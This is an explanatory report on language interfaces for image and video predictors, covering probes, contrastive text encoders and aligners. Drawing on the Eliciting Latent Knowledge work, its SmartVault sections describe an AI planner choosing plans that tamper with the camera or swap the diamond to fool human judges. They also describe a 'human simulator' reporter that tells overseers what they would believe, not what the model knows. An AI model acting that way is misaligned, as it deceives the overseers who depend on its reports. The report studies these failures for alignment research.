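# Attaching language interfaces to models that predict images, video and other non-text data

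## What the interface is attached to, and the two things it might report

A language interface is a trained component that turns a machine-learning model's internal numbers into words, or into scores for words. A model trained on images, video, sensor readings or sequences like the moves of a board game may become very good at predicting what comes next, but nobody can ask it a question, because its inputs and outputs contain no text. Researchers attach a language interface to find out what such a model has learned about the world. They usually train the interface on captions, labels or answers that people produced while looking at the same kind of data.

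The people who wrote the text saw the picture but not the model's internal numbers. An interface trained on that text might therefore describe the model's own state, or it might produce what a person would have written about the picture. On most pictures, the results would be identical.

### A predictor without words

In this report, "predictor" means the wordless model. A well-documented example is V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images, without captions.

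Training works by hiding parts of a clip. The software cuts the clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels in area, and drops some of them. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into vectors, which are just long lists of numbers. A second network takes these vectors, along with markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and outputs a guess at the vectors that belong in the gaps. The target for that guess comes from a copy of the encoder that processes the whole clip. Training pushes down the difference

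‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with holes, y the full clip, E the encoder, P the second network, Δ the position markers and Ē the copy, whose weights are a running average of the encoder's. The double bars add up the absolute differences, and only the missing blocks count. (Assran and colleagues reserve the name "predictor" for P. Here it covers the whole wordless model.)

The encoder outputs vectors called features, and the features for one input make up the predictor's latent state. After training, researchers often freeze the encoder, which means they leave its weights unchanged while they train something else on top. An interface on a frozen encoder therefore cannot alter the state it is meant to describe.

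The formula has no terms for cups, hands or gravity, so if V-JEPA 2 encodes something about a cup, it does so because that helps to fill the gaps. A fact that never helps fill them may be missing from the latent state, and then no interface can extract it. Assran and colleagues chose to predict features instead of pixels so that training could ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

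The same team also froze the encoder and trained a new network on less than 62 hours of unlabeled robot video. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the frames so far and a possible action, and predicts the features of the next frame. The team used it to plan the movements of robot arms, which picked up and placed objects in two labs where the team had collected no training data.

### The SmartVault

Much of this subject's vocabulary comes from a thought experiment with a similar predictor. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a camera and a vast number of moving parts. Nobody knows how to operate all the parts well, so an AI system does it. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People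 judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for action sequences whose predicted footage they would approve of.

Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. The search may therefore choose a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, because the footage looks just as good as if the diamond were safe. The predictor still got the footage right, which it probably couldn't have done for a long, intricate plan without somehow keeping track of the swap.

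To get that information, Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the predictor, a language interface called the reporter. It shares all the predictor's computation about what is going on and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to collect scenes simple enough that people can be sure of the answer, and reward it for matching their answers. Most of the argument is about whether its answers will still be true in scenes where people can't tell, as this method hopes.

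### What it means for a state to encode a fact

It is easy to say that the predictor "knows" about the swap, and harder to say what that amounts to. The simplest test is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on frozen features to find out whether they can read a given fact from them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it as

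softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the vector of features, W a matrix of weights and b a vector of offsets. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into one probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts only W and b. The probe never influences the model, and Alain and Bengio compare it to a thermometer. It does need examples with known answers, but these need not come from captions: an experimenter who speeds up a clip knows its speed without asking anyone.

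The probe is linear because a more powerful classifier could work out the answer for itself from raw pixels, so its success would be little evidence about the model. Each layer of a network computes from the layer before, so no layer can contain more information about the input than the previous one. Yet when Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error fell from 99% on the input to 31% at the last block they measured, because the later layers had put the same information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

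A good probe score is still weak evidence. On a set of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, a layer can also hold leftover information from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts theories of what a state represents by two conditions. Under an information condition, a state represents something if it reliably varies with it, for instance under the conditions in which the system learned. Under a use condition, the state must also drive further processing related to that thing. Chalmers's example is a wordless predictor that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Probes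 could read off which squares held black tiles. When the researchers changed the network's internal activity to encode a white tile on a square in place of a black one, its next moves suited the altered board, which is much better evidence of representation than the probe result alone.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but their informal criteria are close to the same two requirements. Some feature of the computation should track the fact robustly, and that tracking should be a cause of the model's good predictions. A state that meets both requirements encodes the fact in the full sense, but reading the fact from a state with a linear probe does not by itself show that the state meets them.

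### Four quantities

Take one clip and one question with a definite answer. Four things can now differ:

- the fact, f: what is true in the place that the camera filmed;
- the predictor's best guess, g: the answer that its latent state supports;
- the describer's answer, d: what a person, or a model that imitates people, would say about the same clip;
- the interface's answer, a: the words that actually come out.

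A direct translator is an interface that gives the predictor's best guess as its answer, so a = g on every input, including inputs unlike any in its training. A human simulator is an interface that gives the describer's answer, so a = d.

To show how each might work internally, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables joined by arrows that show which ones depend on which. The person's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "in a robber's pack." The predictor's net might instead have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. A direct translator finds the diamond among these points and reports which of the person's options matches its location, which is what the person *should* believe. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage, including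 the predicted part, from the predictor and works out what the person *would* believe based on them.

Training compares a with d, not with f or g, because the labels are the describer's answers. If the predictor's best guess and the describer's answer agree on every training clip, a perfect translator and a perfect simulator get the same score, so the data don't favor either one. If the describer is wrong about something the predictor gets right, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. Labels from a better-informed source would help, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, said in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of.

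An interface can also follow neither quantity. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, attached a language model to a frozen encoder from the V-JEPA family and asked it 540 questions about relative playback speed, each with three possible answers. A linear probe on the frozen features was right 86.7% of the time. The language model, after training on ordinary captions and questions, was right 33.7% of the time, which is about chance. Its answers did not reflect the speed information in the features. They were also a poor imitation of a person, who could presumably see at least some of the speed differences.

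Part of the reason is that captions leave so much out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) searched several large caption collections for words about position, number, time and negation, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. It estimates that in LAION-2B, a huge set of images and texts from the web, only 0.1% of captions express a spatial relation and 1.7% a count. Someone with a photo of two pets writes "a cat and a dog" because saying which one is on the left would suggest that it matters. Nobody captioning a photo of a boy throwing a ball adds that the ball will come down. A video predictor, however, benefits from encoding where things are and where they are going. So the describer may differ from the predictor by omitting such details as well as by getting them wrong.

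### One scene, five ways

Suppose the vault's camera works perfectly. A thief walks in, stands with their back to the lens, and swaps the diamond for a glass copy. Afterwards, the camera shows a sparkling stone on a pedestal. But glass reflects light slightly differently from diamond, so a model can predict the later frames a little better if it keeps track of which stone is there. The question is "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

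| What happens | Fact | Predictor's best guess | Describer's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief leaves the pedestal bare | No | No | No | No | No |
| A swap that alters the glint slightly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A swap with a copy too good for the predictor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
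| No swap, but a failing lamp alters the glint | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A training set that contains only nights without a theft and thefts that are obvious on camera cannot separate the two interfaces. Christiano and colleagues care about the case where a real swap changes the glint only slightly, so that the predictor has the information and a person watching the footage does not. The human simulator is useless in that case because it only repeats what a person could conclude from the footage.

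With the very good copy, both interfaces give the same false answer. The direct translator is still working correctly, because it is meant to report the predictor's best guess, and that guess was mistaken. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and note that an honest reporter would lose points whenever a human operator thought of a trick that also fooled the AI.

In the case of the failing lamp, the predictor has wrongly inferred a swap. The direct translator reports that error, while the human simulator happens to be right. A report is faithful if it matches the predictor's best guess (a = g) and true if it matches the fact (a = f), and it can be either one without the other.

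Grading interfaces by accuracy can therefore rank them the wrong way round if the tester wants the predictor's own view. Suppose a test has 1,000 clips, with 980 quiet nights, 5 swaps that the predictor picks up and 15 failing lamps that it mistakes for swaps. The direct translator gets 985 answers right. The human simulator gets 995 right but misses all 5 swaps. The ranking would be the same even if the tester knew exactly what happened in every clip. The predictor's view can be useful even when it is wrong. An engineer who hears that the predictor has inferred a swap under a failing lamp has found a fault in the predictor that a human simulator would have hidden.

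### When the predictor has no state for the word

All this assumes that the predictor has a best guess about the question, which it may not. The diamond's position is an easy case, since points in space map neatly onto "inside the vault." Christiano and colleagues call the general problem an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor divides up the world differently from the person. It might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, in which case a translation exists but could be long and complicated. They worry most about a messier mismatch, in which the predictor's internal variables are not recognizable as concepts at all.

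Whether someone stole the diamond depends on who owns it. Footage of a thief carrying it out might continue in much the same way as footage of the owner doing so, so distinguishing the two may do little to improve a video predictor's accuracy. If the predictor doesn't distinguish them, g has no value for the question "Was the diamond stolen?" and a direct translator would have nothing to translate. An interface that had learned from captions could still answer fluently, but its answer would have to come from the describer's habits or from guesswork, and a user couldn't tell this from the wording.

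A model may also have contents that no sentence of our language expresses. Chalmers argues that interpreters should allow for such contents, and that writing them down even imperfectly may require new notation. Christiano and colleagues set these cases aside and consider only plain questions about concrete things, where a wrong answer would be indisputably wrong. That is a sensible place to begin, but it leaves out many questions people would like to ask.

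### The kinds of interface and the text they need

In practice, the words in an interface come from people's descriptions of pictures, sometimes indirectly.

One method is to train a text encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, so that each caption's vector is close to that of its picture. This requires a great many captioned pictures. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs from the internet for CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Another method is to fit an aligner, a simple map from a trained predictor's features into a space like CLIP's. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) fitted theirs on images alone, so all the language came from the captions used to train CLIP. A third method is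 a concept bottleneck, which makes a model base its final decision on scores for named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built models that needed concept labels for their training images, such as ten clinical findings for a knee x-ray.

Researchers can also find the predictor's own recurring features first, without any text, and name them later. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images, to name the features, so the names drew on whatever text that model had learned from. Finally, an adapter is a small network trained on captions and on questions with answers to turn the predictor's features into inputs for a language model. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues used 88.5 million pairs of text with images or video.

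## Training a text encoder to match the predictor's features

A text encoder is usually trained to place a caption's vector close to its picture's by contrastive training, in which it learns to tell a picture's own caption from the captions of other pictures. A user can then supply candidate sentences, and the resulting interface scores how well each one fits a picture, but it doesn't write sentences itself.

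What those scores show about a predictor that doesn't use text depends mostly on which parts of the system the captions could change. CLIP trains its image and text encoders together on captioned images. Locked-image tuning, which Google researchers proposed later in 2021, freezes an already trained image encoder and trains the text encoder to match it.

### How contrastive training works

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a network to write each picture's caption word for word. This was slow because many different texts can accompany the same picture. They measured progress on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos sorted into 1,000 categories. A network that predicted only which words were in the caption, regardless of order, learned the categories three times faster. Training the network to match whole captions to pictures, instead of predicting words, made learning another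 four times more efficient.

One step of training takes a batch of N pictures and their N captions:

1. The image encoder turns each picture into a vector of features, and the text encoder turns each caption into another.
2. Two trained matrices, one for each side, bring the vectors to the same number of dimensions. The software then scales every vector to length 1.
3. The software takes the dot product of every picture vector with every caption vector. This fills an N × N table of similarities, with the true pairs on the diagonal. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.
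4. It divides every similarity by a small positive number τ, the temperature. A softmax along each row gives the probability of each caption for that picture, and a softmax down each column gives the probability of each picture for that caption.
5. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the true pairs.

If uⱼ is the vector of picture j and vⱼ the vector of its caption, the loss is

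L = −(1/2N) Σⱼ [ log( exp(uⱼ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uⱼ·vₖ/τ) ) + log( exp(uⱼ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ·vⱼ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm compares picture j with all the captions, and the second compares caption j with all the pictures. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between similarities. CLIP learns the temperature during training. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) reports that it ended up at 0.01. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, so each picture was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

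### A batch of three pairs

Suppose a batch contains photos of a cat, a dog and a bus, and the encoders currently produce these similarities:

| | "a cat" | "a dog" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Dog photo | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Bus photo | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

With τ = 0.1, the scores for the cat photo are 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 12.18 and 2.72, which sum to 34.99. The correct caption gets a probability of 20.09/34.99 = 0.574, so its loss term is −log 0.574 = 0.555. The correct captions for the dog and bus photos get probabilities of 0.583 and 0.802. Down the columns, the correct photos for the three captions get 0.631, 0.515 and 0.819. The average of the six negative logarithms is 0.44, compared with log 3 = 1.10 if all three options were given equal probability.

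With the same similarities and τ = 0.01, the probability of the right caption for the cat photo rises to 0.993, and the loss falls to about 0.01. The encoders then have little left to learn from this batch. They can match all three captions without encoding the cat's size or where the bus was going.

Training on captions can also remove information from an image encoder's features. Suppose two photos both have the caption "a cat and a dog", but the cat is on the left in one and on the right in the other. If no other photo matches the caption nearly as well, its probability is split between the two as p and 1 − p, and the loss contains −log p − log(1 − p). This is 1.39 when p is 0.5 and 2.41 when p is 0.9, so the loss is lowest when both photos match the caption equally well. If the image encoder is also being trained, it will learn to keep the cat's side from affecting how well a photo matches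 this caption.

The formula compares pictures only with captions, and it rewards a true pair for being closer than the alternatives. Fahim and colleagues found that paired vectors can stay apart even under ideal conditions. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders the same 2,048 photos, and shifted the vectors so that the two sets overlapped at the start. After training brought the loss to zero, a linear classifier could identify which encoder a vector came from with 100% accuracy. A score therefore mainly shows which of the candidate sentences fits a picture best, and is a poor measure of whether a sentence is true of the picture.

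### When the captions train both encoders

Both of CLIP's encoders started from random weights, so its image encoder learned only by matching pictures with captions. A CLIP score depends on what that encoder learned. It doesn't measure what a separate predictor such as V-JEPA 2 learned, because the calculation doesn't use the predictor's features. CLIP can help only indirectly, when researchers map the predictor's features into CLIP's space.

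Researchers could instead put the predictor in place of CLIP's image encoder and train its weights on the captions, but the interface would then describe an altered model. *LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared frozen and trainable image encoders. Each system trained on 4 billion images with text from the web, then classified ImageNet photos given the category names but no labeled examples, a test known as zero-shot classification. Accuracy was 70.1% with a pretrained image encoder that stayed frozen, 57.2% with a pretrained image encoder that continued training on the captions, and 50.6% when the image and text encoders both started from random weights.

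The frozen image encoder gave a higher loss than the adjustable one on the training captions, but a lower loss on other image-text datasets. When Zhai and colleagues tested the image features alone, they found that training on captions had made them less useful outside the training data. The adjustable encoder had become better at matching images to captions by these particular writers, but had lost some of what it had learned before.

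Freezing had a less clear advantage in finding the right caption for a photo, where the adjustable encoders sometimes overtook the frozen one after very long training. This fits the same explanation, since finding captions tests how well a system predicts what people wrote.

### When the image encoder is frozen

Locked-image tuning is closer to translation because the only thing the interface receives about a picture is the predictor's latent state. Let h be the frozen features, A the matrix on the image side and v the vector of a sentence. Before scaling, the score is

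v·(Ah) = (Aᵀv)·h

which is a weighted sum of the features. In other words, the text encoder turns a sentence into the weights of a linear probe. (Scaling changes all the scores for one picture by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which sentence wins.) If two pictures get different scores for a sentence, their latent states must differ too. And if the scores reliably track some fact, the features must carry information about it, although this doesn't show that the predictor uses that information.

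The simple formula also limits how the interface could simulate a person. It can't work out what someone would conclude from the footage unless the features already contain the answer in a form a weighted sum can extract. But the training target is still the describer's text, so if people write "a diamond on a pedestal" whenever they see a sparkling stone there, the text encoder will match the sentence to the sparkle.

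Many of the image encoders that Zhai and colleagues froze had learned from labeled images, and labels are a limited form of language. Their best system used one of these encoders and scored 85.2% on ImageNet, compared with CLIP's 76.2%. To test how much the labels matter, they compared five image encoders with the same architecture but different training. They froze each one and trained a new text encoder for it on 15 million captioned photos. Two of the five, MoCo-v3 and DINO, had learned from ImageNet's photos without the labels.

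| Image encoder | Labels in its training | Right ImageNet category, zero-shot | Right caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 | None | 55.4% | 33.5% |
| DINO | None | 55.5% | 33.4% |
| AugReg, large ImageNet-21k collection | Yes | 55.9% | 30.3% |
| AugReg, standard ImageNet | Yes | 64.3% | 25.4% |
| AugReg, photos of places | Yes | 28.5% | 25.1% |

The encoder trained on ImageNet's own labels did best on ImageNet's categories but was much worse than the label-free encoders at finding captions. DINO's features gave 55.5% accuracy on the categories, where guessing would give 0.1%, which is good evidence that features learned without any words can still correspond to many words. A simple classifier trained on DINO's features with ten labeled photos per category got 61.2%, so the text matching missed some of the category information in those features, though not very much.

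Object categories are an easy case because captions often mention them. Zhai and colleagues also tested many of their models on counting objects and judging distances and angles. Even after they used 800 labeled images per task to choose the best wording for the candidate sentences, the results were close to random guessing. They left open how to make such models count. Either the features didn't contain the number of objects or the text encoder hadn't learned to find it, and the scores alone don't show which.

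The answer also depends on how the candidate answers are worded. Zhai and colleagues report that they could easily get the answer they wanted by changing the other candidates until those ranked lower. Anyone using such an interface to question a predictor has to choose the candidates, and a poor choice can produce an answer that the predictor's state doesn't support.

### What people leave out

Caption writers choose which facts to mention. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) give two examples in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*. A bicycle appears in two photos, but people mention it in only one, presumably because it is beside the point in the other. People describe a Vespa scooter as yellow but leave out the color of yellow bananas, since bananas are usually yellow. This selectiveness is called human reporting bias. Misra and colleagues warned that a classifier that learns directly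 from such text will mimic the bias of the people who wrote it. Six years later, Christiano and colleagues used the term "human simulator" for this kind of model.

COCO is a collection of everyday photos with five captions each. Separate annotators marked the objects in every photo, and Misra and colleagues compared these marks with the captions. The most frequently omitted kind of object was mentioned in the captions only about half as often as it appeared in the photos. For many kinds of object, most of the omitted ones were small or medium-sized in the picture.

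Their remedy splits the prediction in two. For each word and picture,

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned | present) × P(present) + P(mentioned | absent) × P(absent)

where every probability also depends on the picture. Suppose the system is 95% sure that the bananas are yellow, and that people mention the color 10% of the time when it is there and 1% when it isn't. The predicted chance of a mention is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 10%. For an equally yellow Vespa, whose color people mention 80% of the time, it is about 76%. The system can be right about both captions without having to deny that bananas are yellow.

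The training data show only whether people mention a color, so under the formula a 10% chance of a mention could also mean that the color has a 10% chance of being present and people always mention it. Misra and colleagues started by assuming that people mention exactly what is present, and let the system revise that assumption only in the second half of training.

The split helped somewhat. On 73 kinds of object, a standard system trained on captions scored 63.7 out of 100 for average precision, a measure of how well it ranks photos that contain the object above photos that don't. The "present" output scored 66.8, and a system trained on the true marks scored 76.3, so the split closed about a quarter of the gap. For predicting the captions themselves, the "mentioned" output scored 36.3 and the "present" output 35.1. The gain nearly vanished if the chance of a mention did not depend on the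 picture. What people leave out depends on the scene, and the system learned, for instance, that people mention a hat on a cat but not the color of a pumpkin.

The two outputs are useful because "mentioned" estimates what the describer would say, while "present" estimates what is true. But the "present" output is the new system's own estimate, which may not match the state of another predictor that researchers want to examine. The method also requires people to mention a thing at least some of the time, because otherwise the captions provide nothing from which to learn the word.

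### Which facts survive contrastive training

Several teams have tried to prove what happens to the omitted facts. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) treats a picture and its text as products of hidden variables. Content variables always have the same value for both, while style variables influence both but may change from one to the other. The remaining variables affect only the picture, like the background of a photo, or only the text, like the phrasing of a sentence.

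The practical loss is hard to analyze, so they study a simpler one:

E‖u − v‖ − ½[H(u) + H(v)]

E is the average over true pairs, u and v are again the vectors of the picture and the text, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out the vectors are. The expression reaches its lowest possible value only when the two vectors in every true pair are equal. At that optimum, the picture's vector can't depend on anything that never affects the text, because the text's vector couldn't change with it. The entropy term prevents the trivial solution of giving every input the same vector, and forces the vectors to vary with all of the content.

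Daunhawer and colleagues concluded that the learned vectors contain only the content, up to an invertible change of coordinates. In simulations, they tried to predict the hidden variables from the learned vectors and scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than the average. Content scored between 0.95 and 1.00, and variables that affected only one side scored 0.00. Style scored 0.00 when it was independent of the content, but up to 0.89 when it wasn't. They also trained on computer-generated scenes with short descriptions. Those vectors captured the shape and position of an object, which were in every description, but mostly lost its rotation and the background color, which were never described.

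Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, reach a similar result through information theory. They divide the information that a picture and its text provide about a question into a shared part, a part found only in the picture and a part found only in the text. Under their assumptions, ordinary contrastive training keeps only the shared part. If the question is which side the cat is on and the captions never help to answer it, all of the relevant information is in the pictures, and training loses it. One of the assumptions is that the vectors learned from each input hold no relevant information that is absent from the other input, which makes the result less surprising.

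*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the account that best fits captions. It distinguishes selection bias, where the text omits a fact about the picture, from perturbation bias, where the text sometimes gets a fact wrong. In the paper's example, a picture of a large black cat has the text "A cat that is red color." The text omits the size and gets the color wrong, so it describes only the shape correctly.

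Cai and colleagues prove that, at the optimum of the simplified loss, the picture and text vectors depend only on facts that neither bias affects, which in the cat example means only the shape. The result holds however the facts influence one another. More data of the same kind would not recover the other facts, because the optimum depends on how the captions relate to the pictures, not on how many there are.

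The proof covers only the learned vectors' direct dependence on a fact, so a fact may still be predictable from the vectors if it correlates with other facts. In one simulation, Cai and colleagues used ten hidden facts. They altered the first two at random in the text, left out the last two, and kept the other six intact. They then used linear regression to predict each fact from the picture vectors. When the facts were independent, the six intact facts scored between 0.95 and 0.99, and the other four scored 0.01 or less. When the facts were correlated, the two altered facts scored 0.67 and 0.57, and the two omitted ones scored 0.63 each, because they could be partly predicted from the intact facts. The pattern was similar for real photos of objects whose color, shape, size, camera height and background varied independently. If the text contained only the color, a classifier could recover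 the color from the picture vectors but did poorly on everything else.

Cai and colleagues note that the simplified loss in their proof may not have the same optimum as the loss used in practice, so the proof does not cover CLIP. Their experiments with practical losses broadly agree with the proof. However, Daunhawer and colleagues found that vectors with more capacity than they need also encode facts that the two sides share only some of the time.

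Cai and colleagues also corrected an earlier version of their theorem, which had stated that the surviving facts could always be recovered exactly. They found a counterexample in which an encoder reaches the lowest possible loss while giving two quite different states the same vector. This affects earlier proofs that used the same argument, including the one behind Daunhawer and colleagues' claim that the change of coordinates is invertible. The corrected theorem guarantees only that small differences in the surviving facts almost always change the vectors.

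A further assumption is that captions omit the same facts every time. Real captions are less consistent. For example, people mention the bicycle in one photo and not in another. Cai and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a large web collection, and found that a typical color term appeared in 2.16% of them and a typical term for photo editing, such as "sepia," in 0.01%. Models trained on this collection were generally better at recognizing the kinds of things that captions often mention. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that frequent mention helps, because an emotion or a texture may also be harder to see than a dog. The counts also don't measure how often something was in the picture but left out of the caption.

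### Facts without words

The theorem applies to systems like CLIP, which train both encoders. If captions never mention a fact or anything correlated with it, then at the optimum the image encoder's final vector doesn't contain that fact, and no question can recover it from the vector. An earlier layer might still contain it, because the theorem covers only the output.

Training on captions can't remove information from a frozen predictor. Suppose a video model encodes which way a ball is moving because this helps it fill gaps in a clip, but no caption mentions the direction. The information stays in the latent state, and a linear probe trained on clips with known directions could find it. Locked-image tuning wouldn't learn to match the words "moving left" to the right combination of features, because nothing in its training connects them. On the image side, it can change only the final matrix,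 and nothing in the training favors preserving the direction. A user who searches for a ball "moving left" will still get a score, but it will depend on how the text encoder handles "moving" and "left" from other contexts. The user can't tell from the score alone that the training captions never covered direction.

Cai and colleagues assume that captions alter facts at random, independently of the scene. But mistaking a glass copy for a diamond depends on the scene, because anyone who sees the same footage is likely to make the same mistake. In the SmartVault, a describer would write "diamond" for both the real stone and a good copy. The captions then share the *look* of a diamond with the footage but omit whether the stone is real, so the text encoder will attach the word "diamond" to the look. The frozen predictor may still encode the slightly different glint of the glass, but "the diamond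 is on the pedestal" will score highly for the copy anyway, just as it would with a human simulator.

Freezing the predictor therefore preserves its knowledge but doesn't guarantee that the interface can express it. When people describe a fact correctly and often, a text encoder trained this way can come close to a direct translator for that fact. For other facts, a wrong or random answer is hard to interpret, because the predictor may lack the information or the interface may be unable to express it. A linear probe trained on labels that don't come from captions can help distinguish these cases. For example, a probe could help explain why Zhai and colleagues couldn't get their models to count. If it could recover the number of objects from the frozen features, the problem would be in the interface.

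## Mapping a finished predictor's features into a text-aligned space

Locked-image tuning needs millions of captioned pictures for each new predictor because it trains a separate text encoder for each predictor. Reusing CLIP's text encoder avoids this requirement. Moayeri and colleagues showed that a simple function, the aligner, can map an ordinary image model's features into CLIP's space, where a user can compare them with the vector of any sentence. Fitting the aligner takes pictures but no captions, and the image model stays frozen.

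When used to question a predictor, this method can miss information that the predictor encodes. The aligner learns to imitate CLIP's image vectors, and CLIP learned from what people write about pictures. Training doesn't reward the aligner for passing on anything that CLIP's vectors leave out.

### Fitting the aligner

Moayeri and colleagues ran ImageNet's training photos through both the image model and CLIP. Each photo gave a pair of vectors: h, the model's features, and u, CLIP's image vector. They then looked for the matrix W and the offsets b that minimize

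(1/N) Σᵢ ‖Whᵢ + b − uᵢ‖²

which is the average squared distance between the mapped features and CLIP's vector for the same photo. This is ordinary linear regression, repeated for each of the numbers in CLIP's vector. About a fifth of ImageNet's photos was enough.

To ask about a concept such as "red food," the user puts it into several templates ("a photo of the large …"), encodes the results with CLIP's text encoder and averages them into one vector, v. A picture's score is the cosine similarity of v and Wh + b (their dot product after scaling both to length 1). When Moayeri and colleagues ranked photos by their "red food" scores, American lobsters came out near the top, and the lowest-scoring lobsters were uncooked.

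The map is affine (weights and offsets only) so that it changes the content of the features as little as possible. As in locked-image tuning, each sentence then acts as a linear probe on the features, here with the weights Wᵀv, where W is the map's weight matrix and v is the sentence's embedding from CLIP's text encoder. The probe itself is not trained on that sentence or any other text.

### What the aligned models could recognize

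These figures are from 2023 and are for small models with about 25 million parameters each, trained only on ImageNet, which is roughly 0.3% of the size of CLIP's training set. On a test with 17 kinds of animal, vision transformers trained without labels or captions reached 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 6%. On a few tests of broad categories, some models did better than the CLIP model whose text encoder supplied the words. A linear map alone can evidently match features learned without language to many common words.

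Two other tests gave more surprising results. Most models were barely better than chance at reading digits, while CLIP also struggled but did much better. Most of them beat CLIP at naming colors, but that test had only eleven plain patches, one for each color, so a single patch changed the accuracy by nine percentage points. Moayeri and colleagues also scored photos for 28 marked attributes, where colors were the least reliable and parts of objects the most.

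The map can also be used to generate words instead of scoring them. A classifier's last layer has one vector of weights for each class, and the classifier predicts the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the features (plus an offset). In a method they called concept-to-text, Moayeri and colleagues took each class's vector from three ImageNet classifiers, rescaled it and mapped it into CLIP's space. They then used an existing method to steer GPT-2, an early language model, with the mapped vector as it completed "Image of a" with a single word.

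Human raters looked at photos from each class and judged the word relevant in more than 92% of cases for all three classifiers. But "relevant" included words for other objects common in the photos, and the word described the main object in only 60% to 71% of cases. For "water tower," one classifier's vector came out as "freeway." Moayeri and colleagues take this as a sign that such a classifier may rely on the surroundings, but the word might also come from associations in CLIP or GPT-2. The same classifier's vector for "American alligator" came out as "Florida," which a model that has only processed photos can hardly represent, so that word must depend heavily on those associations. The output doesn't show whether "freeway" does too.

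### What least squares keeps and drops

The formula for fitting the aligner determines what it can pass on. Suppose for a moment that the aligner could be any function m, not just an affine one. Many pictures may produce the same features h, and CLIP may give each of them a different vector. Let E[u | h] be the average of those vectors. Then

E‖m(h) − u‖² = E‖m(h) − E[u | h]‖² + E‖u − E[u | h]‖²

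where E on its own means the average over all pictures. There is no cross term because, for every h, the differences between u and its average cancel out. The last term doesn't depend on m, so the best function is the one that makes the term before it zero:

m(h) = E[u | h]

The ideal aligner returns the average of CLIP's vectors over all inputs that give the predictor the same features. An affine aligner gives the closest affine approximation to that average. Its weights are W = Cov(u, h) Cov(h)⁻¹, where Cov(u, h) is the covariance matrix between CLIP's vector u and the predictor's features h, and Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the features. A feature gets zero weight if it is uncorrelated with both the entries of CLIP's vector and the other features.

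For example, suppose a video predictor has two features, one for whether a car is red (+1) or blue (−1) and one for whether it is fast (+1) or slow (−1). CLIP takes still images, so it gets one sharp frame from each clip. To keep the arithmetic simple, let CLIP's vector be a single number that depends only on color.

| Clip | Color feature | Speed feature | CLIP's number | Aligner's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
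| Red, fast | +1 | +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Red, slow | +1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blue, fast | −1 | +1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Blue, slow | −1 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

With a weight w₁ for color, a weight w₂ for speed and a constant term b, the average squared error is (w₁ − 0.6)² + w₂² + b². This is smallest when w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = b = 0. The aligner therefore drops speed completely, although the predictor encodes it and a linear probe trained on clips with known speeds would always predict it correctly.

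The user can still ask about "a fast car." CLIP's text encoder will embed the phrase, perhaps toward the red end if people who caption red sports cars often describe them as fast. Every red car will then score high for speed, and the interface will even do better than chance if red cars in the test clips are faster on average.

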